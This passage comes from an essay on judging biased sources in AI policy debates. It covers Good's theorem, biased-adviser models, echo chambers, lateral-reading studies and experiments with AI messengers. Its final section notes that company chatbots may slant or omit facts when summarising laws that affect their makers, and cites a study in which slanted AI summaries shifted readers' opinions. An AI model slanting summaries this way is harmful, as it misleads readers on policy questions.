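- **Looking is free.** As Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out, this excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- **People revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.** Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos showing that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully or cling to their beliefs.
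- **Looking doesn't change what the acts are worth.** *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, gives the example of someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense and would spoil it by learning who the villain is.
- **Beliefs have exact probabilities.** Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise.

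Real readers always break the first assumption and often the second. The theorem also holds only on average, so free evidence can still mislead someone in a particular case.

Ahmed and Salow argue that looking at evidence can hurt even a perfect reasoner. In one example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to 60 positions, and people can judge its position only to within one. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, someone who looks learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so they bet on even and lose. They likewise bet on odd and lose whenever the hand is at an even position. Someone who didn't look would sensibly refuse both bets. Philosophers disagree about whether the example correctly describes what people learn from a glance, and even if it does, it gives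 little reason to avoid newspapers.

### When a biased adviser is worth more than a neutral one

Good's theorem doesn't help a reader choose between sources when there isn't time for all of them. Calvert's 1985 model of biased advice addresses that choice for a political decision maker. In the model, a biased adviser can be worth more than a neutral one, because an advocate's statement against their own interest is strong evidence.

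Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a testing law works and will support it unless that confidence falls below 50%. The table shows what happens if an adviser says that the law won't work.

| Adviser | Chance of saying so if the law works | Chance if it doesn't | Reader's confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 75% | 57% |
| Usually supports such laws | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Usually opposes such laws | 60% | 98% | 71% |

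Only criticism from the usual supporter would change the reader's decision. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn leaders of a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

The example only partly supports reading the other side, because its most useful adviser is on the reader's own side. Calvert concluded that selective exposure is sometimes rational, even when biased advice is no easier to get. For someone who favors AI safety laws, a safety advocate's criticism of such a law may be more informative than another attack from Sacks.

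Moderate opponents can still be useful. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) extended Calvert's model to advisers who choose what to say strategically. Suppose a leader slightly favors a project, valuing it at 2 plus an unknown effect between −10 and 10. An adviser knows the effect but may value the project differently, and says only yes or no. By Letterie and Swank's formula, the leader can expect 2 without advice, 3.6 with an adviser of the same leaning, and 3.2 with one who leans against the project by 2 (valuing it at −2 plus the effect). If the adviser leans against it by more than 6, the leader will ignore a "no", so the advice is worthless.

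Letterie and Swank also found that a leader who has to persuade a skeptical parliament may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's position. Similarly, in the model in *A Spatial Theory of News Consumption and Electoral Competition* (Chan and Suen, 2005), a slightly partisan news outlet that a party's supporters trust does more to moderate the party's policies than a perfectly centrist one.

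The best choice of source also depends on how sure the reader is. Che and Mierendorff (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, modeled a person with limited attention choosing between sources biased in opposite directions. In the model, people with extreme beliefs did best with sources biased toward those beliefs, while people with moderate beliefs did best with sources biased against their beliefs. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2007), an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker has more reason to gather evidence but reveals less of it. The decision maker is still better off with some disagreement than with none.

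Unlike a yes-or-no adviser, an article can also contain facts. Readers who have made up their minds may therefore want verdicts from dissenters on their own side, but may still need the other side's reporting to learn what their usual sources have missed.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people can lose touch with other views. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear those views, often by accident, as when they get their news from friends who share their politics. An echo chamber teaches its members to distrust outsiders. Members may still hear the other side every day, so the mix of news sources in people's browsing records is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

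Nguyen thinks hearing the missing facts can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a commentator tells an audience that corrupt journalists will deny a story, and the journalists then deny it. The audience expected the denial, so they give it little weight. They may even trust the commentator more for predicting it, although honest journalists would also have denied a false story. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption".

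Nguyen's example is "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex-trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread then decided he was a paid actor.

An echo chamber can also make independent outsiders look like a single source. Someone who believes that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" pays for every warning about AI will treat warnings from a hundred researchers as the opinion of one donor. Someone who thinks the AI industry has bought every critic of regulation makes the same mistake.

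Nguyen relies on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host who constantly attacked the mainstream media. They found that his listeners could keep their beliefs despite frequent exposure to opposing views. But the Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN learned from it, even after years of attacks on that network. Distrust evidently makes correction harder but does not always prevent it.

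Nguyen thinks the way out is to rebuild trust. Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, was a rising star of white nationalist radio before going to college, where almost everyone shunned him. A Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black eventually gave up his beliefs and spent years forming new ones. One case can't show how often this works, but it suggests that facts alone might not have been enough.

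Distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany had good reason to distrust most people. But it is a mistake to distrust people only because they are outsiders, whatever their record. Readers who have learned to dismiss everything from safety advocates, or everything from accelerationists, will have trouble discovering their own side's errors, because they ignore the people most likely to point them out.

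### False balance, poor opponents and lost time

Reading both sides can make a one-sided question look open. Worsnip discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that "balanced" reports set the main findings of climate science beside contrary opinions, however weak the evidence for those opinions. Similarly, if nine out of ten experts agree and someone reads one essay from each camp, the experts may seem evenly split.

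This is an objection to giving both sides equal weight, not to reading both. But someone who spends half their reading time on a minority view may forget that it is one. That risk is smaller on questions that divide experts, such as how dangerous future AI will be, than on questions they agree on, such as whether SB 53 has a revenue threshold.

Readers may also choose the other side's worst writers, which lets them feel open-minded without facing a serious argument. A weak essay is evidence against a position only if we could expect the position's defenders to do better in that essay. An insulting post by an anonymous accelerationist is therefore almost no evidence about the case against testing laws. Mill's advice to hear a position at its most persuasive is the right remedy, and Worsnip also recommends looking for better representatives of the other side.

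The objection that this reading takes time is harder to dismiss. Worsnip replies that people can change the mix of news they read without reading more, and thinks this is always an improvement. The earlier example of the two newspapers shows that it isn't always. A person with time for 16 reports would learn 16 facts from the careful newspaper, but only about 13 from eight randomly chosen reports in each newspaper, because some facts would be repeated. Napolitano reports a similar argument from Jennifer Lackey, that people with limited attention may form more reliable beliefs by keeping to a few well-chosen sources.

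But readers can choose what to read in the second newspaper. Someone who reads the careful one first, then scans the second's headlines for stories the careful one didn't run, could find the two missing facts in a few minutes.

### When discounting fails

Readers can discount a biased source instead of avoiding it, and reading both sides helps them decide how much to discount. Suppose a reader finds eight well-supported stories against a testing law in an opposing newspaper, and their usual newspaper ran only two of them. The usual newspaper seems to run about a quarter of such stories, so when it next runs one, it has probably left out about three others.

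Readers can't discount for a filter they don't know about, as with the guest who doesn't know what happened at the door. Discounting also can't supply missing facts. The reader in the last example may correctly guess that three stories are missing, but has to look elsewhere to find out what they were.

Readers can also misjudge how much to discount a source for its bias. If they discount too little, a hack's essay can persuade them to vote against a good law. Reading the other side is pointless for someone who believes nothing it publishes, and people are likely to discount their opponents more than their friends.

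## How can a reader use an AI policy source that has a stake in the outcome?

Readers can learn something from almost any AI policy source with a stake in the outcome, provided that it makes claims they can check. Avoiding every such source would leave little to read, since many of the people who know the subject best work for AI companies, campaign groups or governments. Readers can't believe all of them either, because they contradict each other. A workable procedure has five steps:

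1. Separate claims about people's motives from claims about what a policy does.
2. Mark the claims that a reader can check, for instance in a bill, a company's published rules or a lobbying record.
3. Ask which way the source's interest points, and whether the source would have made the same claim if it were false.
4. Look for what an informed opponent would add.
5. Decide whether to read the source, discount it or skip it.

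It makes sense to check a source's argument before weighing its author's stake in the outcome, because an argument that a reader has fully checked no longer depends on its author. The stake matters for claims the reader must take on trust. Skipping a source is reasonable when it leaves nothing the reader can check, when its author has a record of false claims, or when another source gives the same facts in less time.

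### Three texts without the personal material

David Sacks's post about Anthropic is industry-aligned criticism of safety regulation. Jack Clark's Berkeley speech is an AI company's case for more regulation, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* is a campaign against a company.

| Text | Personal material | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's post | Anthropic spreads fear in order to capture regulation | State AI rules are damaging startups, and Anthropic is mainly responsible for the rules |
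| Clark's speech | Clark is deeply afraid; others spend huge sums to persuade people that AI is only a tool | Nobody fully understands today's AI systems, which help to build their successors, so the public should make companies publish data about them |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic uses safety as branding, lobbies for itself and wants power | Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and has weakened its safety pledges |

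The remaining claims in Sacks's post can be checked, but the post offers no evidence for them. Idaho and Illinois passed AI laws in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so the company didn't start the trend, though it may have had more influence on later laws. SB 53 exempts smaller companies, but other state laws may not, so the exemption doesn't settle whether state AI laws hurt startups. A good test would compare the number of new AI companies, and the money they raise, in states with and without such laws.

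Sacks reportedly has stakes in companies with ties to AI, which give him an interest in the conclusion he reaches. He would probably have opposed state rules whether or not they hurt startups, so his claim that they do is weak evidence. Readers can disregard the post as evidence about SB 53 and look for an answer to its question about startups in a longer source, in which a critic names a particular duty and estimates its cost to a small company.

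Readers can also check parts of Clark's speech, such as the boat race, which researchers described publicly in 2016. Albergotti quotes a central claim from the speech: "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand." Readers needn't rely on Clark for this, because outside researchers can test how well anyone can explain a public model's answers. But they have to rely on AI companies for much of what they know about how far unreleased models help build the next ones.

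Anthropic would like its customers and investors to hear that its systems are "extremely powerful". It has less to gain from admitting, in the same sentence, that it doesn't understand them, so the admission deserves more weight than the claim about power.

An informed opponent would dispute how fast AI is improving. Albergotti reports that Sacks thinks the predictions of catastrophe and mass unemployment were wrong, and that AI is improving gradually in a competitive market. Albergotti added in October 2025 that AI still had trouble with simple tasks and would need human supervision for most work for the foreseeable future. Readers should compare that with what AI systems can do now. An opponent could also point out that publishing data about a dangerous system doesn't make it safe. The case for disclosure needs further support, such as evidence that companies fix problems sooner when the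 public can see them. The speech is worth reading for its argument, but its claims about Anthropic's unreleased systems deserve less weight.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is harder to separate into personal and policy claims because it is about a company's conduct. Readers can check its claim about weaker pledges, and even the word "quietly", by looking for an announcement of the change, but "self-serving" is a judgment about motive.

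Several signatories run or helped to found AI companies, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Igor Babuschkin of River AI and xAI, and George Hotz of the tiny corp. Some of them might gain if investors thought less of Anthropic. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have no such obvious stake.

A defender of Anthropic would compare it with other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not for Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement, so the institute is unlikely to have favored the company. But a company can do better than xAI and still not be safe. The index's reviewers also flagged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models.

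The defender could also quote the organizers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* contains the argument that a developer who holds back alone will fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. It also describes the vicious cycle that results from accepting that argument, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development loosens commitments further.

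A reader can therefore use the statement as a list of claims to check about Anthropic. It helps much less in deciding how to vote on a testing law, because it doesn't propose one. But if its claim about the pledges is right, that is a reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary promises.

### Leaving the page

Checking a source's interests takes time, and most people do it badly. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites while thinking aloud.

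In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two groups of American pediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. In another task, they read an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site describes itself as a project of a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both.

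| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the splinter group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers read laterally, spending an average of 32 seconds on the splinter group's page before opening new tabs to see what others said about it. Historians and students more often stayed on the page and judged the site by its logo, footnotes or ".org" address. Sixty percent of the students thought the splinter group was the more reliable of the two sources, and half of the historians wouldn't choose between them.

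A badly worded search can be as unhelpful as no search. One historian typed the name of a minimum wage site with a space in the middle and got a page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate. A reader who looks up an AI company or campaign group should add a word such as "funding" or "criticism" to the search and skip the group's own pages.

The ten fact-checkers in the study do this for a living. Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (2017) quotes Wineburg as calling the group "the opposite of a random sample". The scoring is a more important limitation for policy arguments. For the minimum wage article, Wineburg and McGrew gave the top score to people who identified the public relations firm, and nobody earned points for finding out whether higher wages do raise food prices. The results are good evidence that lateral reading reveals who is behind a source,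 but they can't show that it leads to better judgments about a policy.

In AI policy, lateral reading is most useful for groups whose backers can't be identified from their names, such as "Think Big" and "Public First". Readers usually already know about the stake that Anthropic or Sacks has. Searching for more will mostly turn up further accusations, so looking up the claim itself is a better use of their time.

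### Can people learn to do it?

Students can learn lateral reading in a few lessons. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested six one-hour lessons in high school government classes. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in regular classes. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report gains from a course that 2,278 students took, though only 316 of them were in classes with a comparison group taught by the same teacher.

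Teaching people to assess sources helps on average, but the results vary widely. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of such teaching. On average, training raised performance by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, 0.55, but its results varied so much that Fendt and colleagues would expect a new study to find anything from a moderate harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44).

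Across all the methods, training improved how people searched (0.51) more than how they judged credibility (0.29), so people may learn to find the right sources without always drawing the right conclusions from them.

Most of these studies took place in schools and universities. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* is a better guide to ordinary adults, because it randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,666 Germans. Some learned lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy information, though not all of the improvements were statistically significant. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the one that had learned neither method, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

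Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. Readers of AI policy need both methods, since someone who only learns to distrust will dismiss accurate sources along with unreliable ones.

### Changing the messenger

Another approach is to change or hide who delivers an argument. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments, with about 2,100 participants in total, in which people read messages that contradicted their views. Everyone in a given experiment read the same text, but some were told that an AI model had written it and others that people had.

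People thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another participant, an expert on health care or a social media influencer. They were also more receptive to a message against their view of vaccination when they thought it came from an AI model rather than an influencer. In the gun control experiment, people rated the other side 40.5 on a scale of warmth if they thought an AI model had written the message, and 36.0 if they thought an advocacy group had.

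Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, seem to contradict this. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages labeled as AI-written raised support by 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more.

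The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Lu and colleagues mostly asked how open people felt to a message and whether they would share it or look for more information. They describe their evidence that people changed their minds as preliminary. Gallegos and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after they read an argument. An AI label may make people more willing to listen to an argument without making it more convincing.

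The topics differed too. Lu and colleagues used health care, vaccines and gun control, on which people expect an opponent to be biased. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues because few people had strong views about them, so there was less suspicion for an AI label to remove. AI testing laws probably fall between the two, with strong feelings among people who follow the debate and weak ones among everyone else.

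*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, which covers 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, also suggests that the messenger's identity matters less than the message. Evidence and a respectful tone made people more open to other views, while an argument's party affiliation had no significant effect. However, in a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a chatbot reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human.

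Crediting an AI with arguments that a person wrote would still be a lie. Openness about AI authorship isn't always good for the reader, though. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports Tormala's warning that people may also be more receptive to false messages if they think an AI wrote them.

### Messengers who break with their side

Readers can also look for people who don't take the position their party label suggests. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant picked a political issue, wrote an opinion on it and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the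 participant.

Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization as the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap beforehand was 47.5 points. They compared each group with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion:

- A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making people warmer toward the other party.
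- A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler toward their own party.
- A chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced it by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

The conversations didn't make people's own opinions on the issue more moderate or more extreme. At least four weeks later, the differences in warmth between the groups had disappeared, but people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

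People who had the surprising conversations also enjoyed them less, and were less willing to have similar ones, than people whose chatbot shared their party and opinion. One encounter with an unexpected ally is therefore unlikely to make someone a regular reader of the other side.

The experiment supports a modest use of such messengers in AI policy. A Republican who dislikes Democrats but wants AI testing might feel slightly warmer toward them after reading Senator Klobuchar's plan. That warmth could make the next Democratic article easier to read, at least for a while, but it wouldn't show whether the plan is good.

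### When an AI writes the summary

A reader could ask a chatbot to remove the names and insults from a policy text and list the claims that remain. This would automate the first step of the procedure, though none of these experiments tested it. The reader would still need the names for any claim they must take on trust, since a statement about a company's internal tests means little to a reader who doesn't know which company made it.

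A chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic is also an interested source on any testing law that its maker would have to follow, even if nobody meant to slant its summary. People may not allow for this if they see AI as neutral, although the experiment with ChatGPT showed that a warning about partisan bias can make them more resistant to persuasion.

Slanted summaries can change opinions. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study in which conservatively framed AI summaries of historical events made readers, mainly those who already leaned conservative, report more conservative opinions. One of the researchers thought the effect depended on readers knowing little about the events, and most people also know little about AI bills.

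A summary can mislead by omission as well as by tone. Leaving out SB 53's revenue threshold makes the law look harsher on startups than it is, while leaving out other states' laws makes the burden on startups look lighter. A second chatbot may catch some omissions, but two AI companies can share an interest in leaving out the same fact, so agreement between their chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader can more safely use the summary as a list of things to find in the original. Sacks's post and *The MisAnthropic Statement* are short enough that reading them takes less time than checking a summary.
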